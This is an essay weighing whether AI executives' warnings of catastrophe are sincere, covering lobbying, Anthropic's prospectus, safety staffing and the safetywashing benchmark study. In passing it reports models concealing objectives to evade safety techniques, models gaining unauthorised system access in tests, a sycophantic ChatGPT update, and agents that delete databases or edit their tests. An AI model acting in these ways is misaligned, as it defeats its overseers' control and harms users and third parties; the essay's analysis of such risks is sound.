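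Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI risks, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. That March, Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The extinction statement followed in May. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its words in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

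Critics want lawmakers to look at specific harms. Bender and Hanna list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, adds that open letters from industry leaders draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". A government worried about wrongful arrests might consult a civil-rights lawyer, but one worried about a runaway superintelligence will consult the people who build AI.

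If the warnings were meant to distract from present harms, they should have begun when rules on those harms came close, and they should come with remedies that burden the companies little. The surge of warnings in 2023 fits that timing, although ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and would also have alarmed sincere people. The first warnings came too early to fit, because nobody was about to pass an AI Act when Zuckerberg was trying to quieten Musk in 2014, Altman was writing about extinction in 2015, or Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016. Distraction could explain why the industry took up the warnings so eagerly in 2023, but not why Musk, Altman and Amodei first gave them.

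The failed moratorium is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an executive who expects rivals to carry on can sincerely want a halt that binds everyone and still refuse to stop alone.

It is also unclear whether the distraction worked. The AI Act became law in 2024 and placed extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, the models the warnings were about.

The comparison with other industries can support either side. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, and he sees the AI companies' behaviour as a cunning innovation. But if exaggerating a catastrophe is such a good way to avoid regulation, it's odd that no chemical or nuclear company discovered this in the previous 70 years. An obvious alternative is that some AI executives talk differently because they are frightened. Kayser-Bril's best reply would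 be that the warnings also work as hype, since the risk of a takeover makes an AI sound powerful, while the risk of a meltdown only makes a reactor sound unsafe.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. A sincere person might do the same. Bender and Hanna think that fears of extinction are fantasy, but people often sincerely believe fantasies, so neither argument shows that executives disbelieve their own warnings.

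The remedies executives propose have changed since 2023. Bender and Hanna called the promises that companies made to President Biden that summer "toothless", and such promises do suit a company that wants to appear to be acting. By late 2026, the danger was less remote, because the warnings concerned incidents that the companies' own models had just caused. Some executives were also asking for binding laws, which might reflect a wish for regulatory capture but not a wish to avoid regulation.

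### Regulatory capture

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI, and a way to pace the whole field. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one, and the government could block training runs or releases, as VandeHei and Allen reported.

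David Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture, arguing that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". To illustrate, suppose compliance costs $50 million a year for a company of any size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual sales, while a start-up with annual sales of $20 million would pay two and a half times its sales.

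Sacks was especially concerned about the many small custom models that businesses run for their own purposes. Whether his objection applies to them depends on whom the law covers. Amodei describes it as legislation for the frontier, so a start-up that adapts a small model might well be exempt. The main burden would then fall on companies trying to join the leaders, which would still benefit the leaders. But safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards. If lawmakers extend the rules to address that risk, Sacks's objection would apply to the start-up again.

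*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Sacks dared the labs to slow down in September, he also said he would prefer product liability to government approval of models. Under product liability, companies would pay for the damage their products do.

Liability works well for products like faulty kettles, but only if the company can pay for the harm. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Someone who really feared these outcomes would therefore want rules that apply before an accident. An executive who only wanted to burden his rivals would ask for the same rules, so we can't infer his motive from the request alone.

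It's more informative to ask whom a proposed rule would hurt. The speed limit on AI building AI would hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as saying that AI building AI is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to rivals without it. An executive who wanted only to burden small competitors could have found a rule that would hurt their own company less. Still, a limit that binds everyone may suit whichever company is ahead when it begins. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a version of the limit internally, but it lasts 14 days, roughly a fifth of what Amodei wants Congress to require.

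Some people who favour regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This objection, like Karpf's to Amodei, would hold even if the executives were sincere.

### What the companies have lobbied for

If companies want regulatory capture, they should support binding rules when someone proposes them. In 2024, California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt to impose binding safety rules on AI in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition seriously weakens the claim that the industry as a whole wants regulation in order to crush small rivals. It also casts doubt on the sincerity of OpenAI's and Google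 DeepMind's leaders, who had signed the extinction statement the year before. They may have had honest objections to the bill, but someone who thinks their product could kill everyone should presumably tolerate a somewhat clumsy law.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. Leaving states free to regulate burdens every developer, including Anthropic.

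In October, *Politico* obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would inspect the labs, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

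*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the company's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July, and found the draft much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any official standard. One lawyer expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not banning the model.

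The draft would also override the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. But Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on companies' security and the dangers of automating AI research.

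This is nearly the opposite of what Sacks complained about. Rules that keep out rivals have to be expensive to follow, and the draft made audits cheap. The draft looks much more like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Hashim thought the experience had made it defensive. That is still regulatory capture in the broad sense of shaping rules to suit oneself, but it doesn't require exaggerating the danger, and a company that only wanted weak rules would do better to keep the public calm.

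The private draft casts more doubt on the sincerity of Anthropic's warnings than the public essay does. Few people were expected to read it, so it had less value as publicity, and its proposals were weaker than the warnings would seem to justify. Anthropic did not disown the draft, and a spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Cimino also promised to revise the part about state laws. Mowshowitz accepted that a lobbyist doesn't open by asking for everything he wants, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had chosen such a weak starting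 point.

Politics makes the sequence harder to interpret. The Republicans who controlled Congress in October had done little to regulate AI, so a company that wanted any law at all might have asked for a modest one. When Amodei published his stronger proposals on 30 November, the Democrats had won control of both houses from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He may have asked for more because stronger rules had become possible, but he may also have been repairing the company's reputation after the leak. If Anthropic lobbies in private for the November proposals when the new Congress meets, the first explanation will look considerably more plausible.

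The executives' appeals have achieved little so far, so if they were an attempt to capture regulators, it has not been working. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after the September essay.

### Sincere and profitable at once

If a warning brings a company customers, recruits or a favourable law, its executives have a motive to give it whether or not they believe it. That motive can't show that they are lying, but it does make the warning weaker evidence of what they believe.

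Suppose half of all AI executives believe in the danger. If warnings are profitable, perhaps 90% of believers and 60% of disbelievers will give them. Of 100 executives, that is 45 believers and 30 disbelievers, so a warning raises the chance that the speaker believes in the danger from 50% to 60%. If warnings cost the company money, perhaps only half of believers and 5% of disbelievers will give them, and a warning raises the chance to about 91%. Profit therefore weakens a warning as evidence of belief, but a warning would be evidence of disbelief only if disbelievers gave warnings more often than believers did.

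Statements that executives made before they had anything to sell can help separate belief from marketing. Amodei writes that the lack of easy answers left him with a "haunting" question about whether to work in AI at all. He gave that account ten years later, when he had a company to defend, but his research on the risks dates from 2016. Altman's February 2015 blog post is less useful, because he was about to help start an AI laboratory and may already have been looking for recruits.

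Someone's early worry also can't show what he thinks now. Ten years of running an AI company might teach him that the danger is greater than he thought, or give him many reasons to decide it is smaller.

Lovely also had private testimony from an employee of a leading AI company, who said that he had discussed the question at length with "basically everyone relevant" and that the concern was usually genuine. Insiders know these people best but also have the strongest reasons to defend them, so the remark deserves some weight, but not much.

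Belief and self-interest can also reinforce each other. In *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, White quotes an essay arguing that Anthropic's safety justifications succeed because the company doesn't regard them as justifications. According to the essay, the company's people believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously enough, and this belief excuses one decision after another. If the essay is right, Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but outsiders still have good reason to distrust their judgement about what is good for everyone else.

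### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. The State of AI had pointed out the month before that the company's officers and directors would have to sign it, and that large banks would underwrite the sale. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the filing, since "we might cause the end of civilization" was "a doozy of a risk factor".

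In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives, and that their abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these the wildest risk factors in history. The risk factors section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

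This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it sounds. Investors sue when a company has hidden a danger and its shares then fall, but they rarely sue because a company listed a danger that never arrived. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, and they could hardly have left out extinction when the chief executive had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The company would have needed the same paragraph even if its leaders privately thought the risk was nonsense.

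The wording is cautious as well. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledged that the concern exists even "within our organization", which would be true even if only one engineer were worried. The statement gives no probability and leaves out what the directors think.

The filing is better evidence where it reports events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it found to take over an administrator's account and reach someone's personal information. The company would be foolish to invent such an incident in a document it could be sued over. The incident also gives executives a concrete reason to worry, though the filing doesn't show how worried they are.

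If Anthropic used warnings of catastrophe to attract investors, those warnings should be most vivid in its prospectus, the most important sales document it has ever written. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misbehaving models as an ordinary technical problem. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but milder than what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere.

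The filing's mild warnings are evidence against hype, but they aren't clearly evidence of sincerity. The executives may be as frightened as they sound in their essays but not have wanted to scare off shareholders, or they may be less frightened and have been more careful when they had to sign their names. Companies usually have a legal incentive to add warnings, so one that tones a warning down must have some other reason, but the filing doesn't show which.

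Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also presents safety as part of what investors are buying. Its cover describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Under that structure, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Amodei has said that responsible practices sometimes attract customers too.

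But the filing also describes safety positions that could drive customers away. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated. The company warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended, and that customers might delay buying, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. So looking careful can do a company more harm than good, at least with some buyers and governments.

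Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He noted that, apart from the evaluators inside its labs, the company would pace its progress only if the whole industry did so. Anthropic missed an opportunity to commit itself. Promising in an essay to give up revenue for safety is easy, but putting that promise in a prospectus would have warned every buyer of the shares in advance and made it much harder for Anthropic to drop quietly.

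## How many safety staff do developers have, and what do they cost?

The biggest frontier developers don't disclose how many safety staff they have, so the best-known count comes from a Bloomberg columnist. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called her figure a "rough estimate" and described investment in safety roles as "a rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful models.

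According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose her method or define a safety role. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the count or tell whether it includes people who write policy or remove abusive accounts.

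The split between companies is even less certain. Mentat mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but these may not be Olson's figures. If they are, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 between them, so OpenAI had more safety staff than Anthropic. That would be surprising, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing it was too blasé about safety, as Olson recounted a month earlier in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). The 200 probably comes from a different count with a looser definition of safety staff.

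Even the total number of employees is uncertain. Olson put Anthropic's workforce at about 2,000 in February, while Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) put it at about 1,500 in March. A hundred safety staff would be 5% of the first figure and nearly 7% of the second.

Olson's estimate is still good enough to show that safety staff were a small minority. If she missed half of them, the true share was under 7%, and if she counted twice as many as there were, it was under 2%. But her estimate is too rough to show which company's leaders care most about safety.

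### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has asked developers how many safety staff they have. It surveyed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, and five answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

In one question, the institute asked each company to describe its technical safety research teams and give their size in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one. It wanted each person counted once, under their main team, and asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, from longer-term research. Honest answers would have settled much of the uncertainty about Olson's estimate.

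Only Z.ai gave a figure for its safety staff, "10+". OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic named four areas of work "and more", and Meta named its teams. Google DeepMind's entry is blank.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave no number in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai answered 20 to 30 in that edition. Its number fell by about half in seven months, probably because the two answers covered different teams rather than because staff left. The earlier answer covered three teams, including one for post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves), while the newer one covered only a "Safety Center" that worked on product safety.

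The larger companies may be silent because their numbers are low, since a company with an impressive number would presumably want to publish it. But a company might also keep quiet because rivals are trying to hire its researchers, or because any number would start an argument about who counts as safety staff. None of the American companies gave a number, so we can't tell from their silence which of them has the most to hide.

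The silence about headcounts is also slight evidence against the idea that safety teams exist for show. A company that hired safety staff mainly to impress the public would want to publicize how many it had. But OpenAI and Anthropic advertise their teams' names and research, and they may get most of the publicity that way without inviting comparisons of headcount.

The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which did not answer the survey. It also counted the safety papers relevant to extreme risks that each company published between 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and xAI none.

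The number of safety papers a company publishes is a poor measure of its safety staff, because testers can spend months examining a model and publish nothing, and a company can keep its findings secret. Google DeepMind published 13 safety papers in 2023 and 9 in 2025, which could mean fewer researchers, longer projects or more secrecy. Anthropic's 46 papers do show, however, that its safety team includes working researchers.

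### How the definition changes the count

The narrowest sensible count includes only people who research catastrophic risks. McAleese (2025) made a count close to this in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He looked for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated their staff in full-time equivalents. For technical safety research, he estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He listed governance staff, who work on rules and policy, separately.

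| Source and definition | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, technical safety research | 40 | 30 | 15 | not listed |
| McAleese, governance | not listed | 10 | 10 | not listed |
| Mentat, undefined "safety" staff | not given | not given | about 200 | 2 or 3 |

The two figures for OpenAI's safety researchers and safety staff differ by a factor of about 13. McAleese made his estimate in September 2025, six months before Olson's column, so hiring probably explains little of the gap. Either the definitions differ or at least one estimate is badly wrong.

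McAleese's readers thought he had counted too few people. One, an academic who works on technical safety, objected that he had counted only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. McAleese agreed that he would miss a researcher who splits their time between ordinary model testing and new alignment methods. If 300 engineers each spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would do the work of 60 full-time staff, but a count based on people's main jobs would include none of them.

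Even McAleese's narrow count covers more than work on preventing catastrophe. It includes work on stopping users from getting round a model's rules, which might prevent a biological attack or just an embarrassing conversation.

A middle definition adds the people who test models for dangerous abilities and those who prevent misuse. Anthropic took this approach in its answer to the survey, listing a "frontier red team" (employees who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses) and a safeguards team alongside its alignment researchers. Olson's 373 may be a count of this kind, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

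The broadest definition adds trust and safety, security and policy. Trust and safety staff deal with fraud, harassment and material that exploits children. Security staff protect the company's systems, including the files that contain its models. Anyone who stole those files could use a dangerous model without its safeguards, but the company would protect the files even if the model were harmless, because they are valuable. Policy staff may draft rules on biological weapons and also lobby against taxes.

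The middle definition is probably the most useful for judging whether executives fear catastrophe. The narrow one leaves out people whose whole job is to keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, while the broad one includes departments that a bank or a social network would also have.

Broad counts can also hide important changes. In August 2024, a former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half of the company's staff who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If OpenAI had hired the same number of fraud investigators over that period, a broad count of safety staff would have shown no change.

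### Headcount, share and growth

Once people agree on a definition, they still have to choose what to measure. A company can look more serious about safety on one measure than on another.

An imaginary developer employs 1,000 people, including 200 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. Over two years it becomes a big business and hires thousands of salespeople and support staff.

| | At the start | Two years later |
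|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| All researchers | 200 | 320 |
| Safety researchers | 50 | 100 |
| Safety share of all employees | 5% | 2.5% |
| Safety share of researchers | 25% | 31% |

The safety team has doubled, but its share of the workforce has halved because the company needed more people to sell the product. A slightly larger share of its researchers now work on safety. A critic could use accurate numbers to argue that the company has lost interest in safety, and its press office could do the same to argue that safety research has never been stronger.

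Something like this may be happening at OpenAI. Intelligibberish reported that the company had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If 200 of the 4,500 worked on safety, that was 4.4% of the workforce. Without any new safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5%, and OpenAI would have to hire about 156 more to keep the share level.

Headcount is the right measure for estimating what a company spends on safety staff. Safety staff as a share of all employees is easy to quote, but it also depends on decisions unrelated to safety, such as opening sales offices. Their share of researchers is more informative, because safety and capability teams compete for many of the same people, and a leader who assigns them to safety gives up capability work they could have done. This share is harder to find, because outsiders need to know both how many researchers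 a company has and how many of them work on safety.

A safety team's growth reflects company leaders' current decisions, whereas its headcount partly reflects decisions they or their predecessors made years ago. But growth rates mislead when a team is tiny. If xAI had two safety employees and hired two more, its team would grow by 100%.

### What job postings add

Job postings are public, so outsiders can use them to see where a company wants to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covers the openings at leading developers in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

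OpenAI was advertising four sales-related jobs for every research job, and research includes capability work. These figures help explain why the safety share of a workforce can fall while the safety team grows. Denain and Hutcheson didn't report safety as a category, so their figures can't be used to count the safety jobs within research.

*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis from May 2026, counted 58 open trust and safety jobs at OpenAI and 195 in sales and related work. It put OpenAI's 60 hardware jobs at 9% of the company's openings, so trust and safety must have made up nearly 9% too. That is well above Olson's 3.4%, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was expanding its work on catastrophic risk, because trust and safety covers so much else. The analysis describes these jobs as a requirement for winning government contracts, "not mission". That may be true,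 but a list of openings can't show why a company wants to fill them.

Researchers also classify the jobs differently. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly ten percentage points above Denain and Hutcheson's figures. Some of the difference may come from counting at different times, and some from how they classified the engineers who help customers install the product. If analysts can't agree on which jobs count as sales, they will have even more trouble agreeing on which count as safety.

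Denain and Hutcheson give two other warnings. An opening is a job the company wants to fill, so 20 openings could mean a large team that is growing or a new team with nobody in it yet. One advertisement for a research engineer could also lead to ten hires, one or none. The company spends almost nothing on a job until somebody takes it.

Job descriptions may be more useful evidence than the number of jobs. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was building a portable device partly from an advertisement for a camera engineer. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises for someone to contain models that try to escape probably expects to need that person. But recruiters know that journalists and rivals read these advertisements, so a company could write a few of them just to make an impression.

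### What the payroll costs

If each safety employee costs $1 million a year, including salary, shares, benefits and overheads, Olson's 373 people would cost the four companies $373 million a year. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone was spending on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, when its annual rate was nearly $40 billion.

The $1 million is an assumption, so it's worth seeing how much depends on it.

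| Assumed cost per person per year | Cost of 373 people | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $187 million | 0.5% |
| $1 million | $373 million | 0.9% |
| $2 million | $746 million | 1.9% |
| $5 million | $1.9 billion | 4.7% |

The comparison also makes the safety payroll look larger relative to computing than it is, because it sets four companies' safety staff against one company's computing bill. Subtracting the reported figures for OpenAI and xAI leaves roughly 170 people. Even if Anthropic employed all of them at $1 million each, they would cost about 0.4% of what it spent on computing.

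A figure of $1 million is far too low for the most sought-after researchers. In mid-2025, Meta was trying to hire the best people from its rivals, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* described reports that it had offered OpenAI staff up to $100 million. One research firm estimated that Meta's typical package for leaders was about $200 million over four years. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic raised pay in response.

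Those offers were for people who could make models more capable, and most safety staff would never receive one. But assigning a researcher of that quality to safety has a large opportunity cost, which is the value of the work given up. If Meta would pay someone $50 million a year for capability work, their current employer may be giving up at least that much by letting them study safety, even if it pays them much less.

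A few such people could account for most of the total cost. Suppose that 10 of the 373 could each do capability work worth $50 million a year, and the other 363 cost $1 million each. The annual cost would be $863 million, more than double the original estimate, and those 10 people would account for 58% of it. So a company that put three of its best researchers on safety might be making a larger sacrifice than one that hired 100 recent graduates, even though it would have far fewer safety staff.

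However, some safety researchers would refuse to work on making models more powerful, so the company gives up no capability work by letting them study safety. Outsiders rarely know which researchers would agree to switch, so they can't calculate the opportunity cost accurately. The payroll also leaves out the computing power that safety researchers use, which could cost more than their salaries.

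How large a safety payroll must be to be convincing depends on what the company gains from being believed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion at an annual rate. If a reputation for caution increased sales by 1%, and the company kept 30 cents of each extra dollar, it would gain about $200 million a year. That would pay for 200 safety staff at $1 million each, probably more people than Anthropic had in March, if Mentat's figures can be combined. So a leader who privately thought the warnings were nonsense could still afford a team of that size.

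## Would a developer that doubted the warnings still pay for a safety team?

A leader who didn't believe the warnings might still want safety staff, because they can make a company's models more useful, reassure its customers, attract researchers and give its lawyers evidence to use in court. Each of these private benefits offsets part of what a safety team costs a doubter. They therefore raise the bottom of the separating range, which is the headcount above which faking belief is no longer worthwhile.

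### How a safety technique became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, began largely as safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. Programmers normally define success for a learning system with a formula, but nobody can write one for "be helpful", and a system that pursues a bad formula hard enough may do damage.

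The 2017 method uses people's choices instead. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices. The original system then practises by trial and error while the reward model scores its attempts. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

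Simulated backflips had little commercial value, but language models turned out to need the same kind of training. A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of its GPT-3 model to follow instructions. In early 2022, it reported that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is also far cheaper to run. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

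After 2022, any developer that wanted customers needed people who could do this work, whatever its leaders thought about extinction. Paying for it in 2017 was slightly better evidence of concern, because the commercial return was uncertain. That evidence was still not strong, because a way to teach machines tasks that nobody can specify was always likely to have some use.

Human feedback rewards a model for pleasing people, so the model can learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it fawned over users, after training that drew partly on their thumbs-up ratings. A developer that doubted the warnings would still fix flattery that embarrassed the company, but it would have much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might learn to deceive the people who rate it.

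### Customers, investors and recruits

A business may switch to another developer if an AI agent deletes its database or edits the tests the agent was supposed to pass. A developer that cared only about sales would therefore pay people to find out why models cheat and how to stop them, which is a large part of what alignment researchers do.

But sales justify only some of this work. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something badly wrong in one of every 10,000. A customer with 50 tasks a day sees a failure about every 200 days and will probably put up with it. The developer sees 100 failures a day. A leader who feared that one of those failures might be an agent copying itself onto outside computers would keep spending to reduce the rate long after customers had stopped noticing the improvement.

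Staff who look for misuse can bring in business too. In August 2025, Anthropic published a report on criminals' use of its models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says the consulting firm Forrester called the report essential reading for heads of corporate security, and security vendors based product proposals on it. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It withheld the model from the public as too dangerous but gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. Altman called Anthropic's general approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to exaggerating a risk before selling the remedy.

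The same commentary calls safety Anthropic's "primary brand differentiator" and an important reason for its high valuation, but doesn't estimate how much safety adds. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. If a reputation for caution accounted for only 1% of that, it was worth $9.65 billion, enough to employ 300 safety staff at $1 million each per year for 32 years. Some investors may dislike caution because it delays products, so the figure could be much smaller or negative.

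A safety team may help a developer as much with recruitment as with sales. Amodei's story about candidates who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices suggests that rivals adopt such practices to compete for staff. If a respected safety team persuaded ten leading capability researchers to stay without the extra $20 million a year that each would otherwise have demanded, it would save the company $200 million a year, enough to pay for 200 safety staff.

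Researchers are harder to fool than customers, since they can ask friends inside the company what the safety team does. A developer that doubted the warnings but wanted to impress researchers would probably have to hire capable people and let them do real work, so even good safety research doesn't show that the chief executive is worried.

### What the safetywashing study measured

Critics call it safetywashing when a company presents work as safety work even though it does little to reduce the risk in question. To find a way to detect this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks (standard tests) are simply the more capable ones.

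The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a single capability score for each model.

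Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, where a higher score always meant a safer model. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
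|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Resisting tricks people have written to make models break their rules | −31.4% |
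| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several of the safety tests were at least as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. A company could train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety without employing any safety researchers.

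The study also lists critics' objection that alignment research has shrunk to "business alignment". On this view, researchers replaced human values with people's preferences, and then with preferences about tasks such as completing code and editing copy. Ren and colleagues consider this and several other arguments too speculative to settle anything, but their figures for the conversation tests fit this objection well.

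The study's attack on alignment research goes further than its evidence. It dismisses many distinctions between alignment and capability as "distinctions without a difference". But ranking chatbots by popularity is a crude way to measure alignment, and a high correlation between the two may only show that researchers needed a better test. The study concedes that if the most worrying failures persist in more capable models, existing alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

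Correlations across models also can't show what a particular researcher achieved. Taller children tend to read better because they are older, but a reading teacher may still be doing a good job. Researchers can judge a safety technique by applying it to one model and comparing the results before and after. Ren and colleagues accept that this helps, but say researchers have often abandoned such rules once a benchmark became popular.

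The study also covered only 26 models. In a sample that small, a correlation weaker than about 40% in either direction could easily be chance, so the figures for fair treatment and for resisting tricks are close to uninformative. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some were tiny even then. The study left out research on models' internal workings because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

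Some of the same researchers later tried to build a test whose scores wouldn't rise with capability alone. Their MASK benchmark, released in 2025, first elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. Larger models scored higher on factual accuracy but were no more honest. That result supports the study's advice to design tests that separate safety from general ability.

### Which work would a doubter skip?

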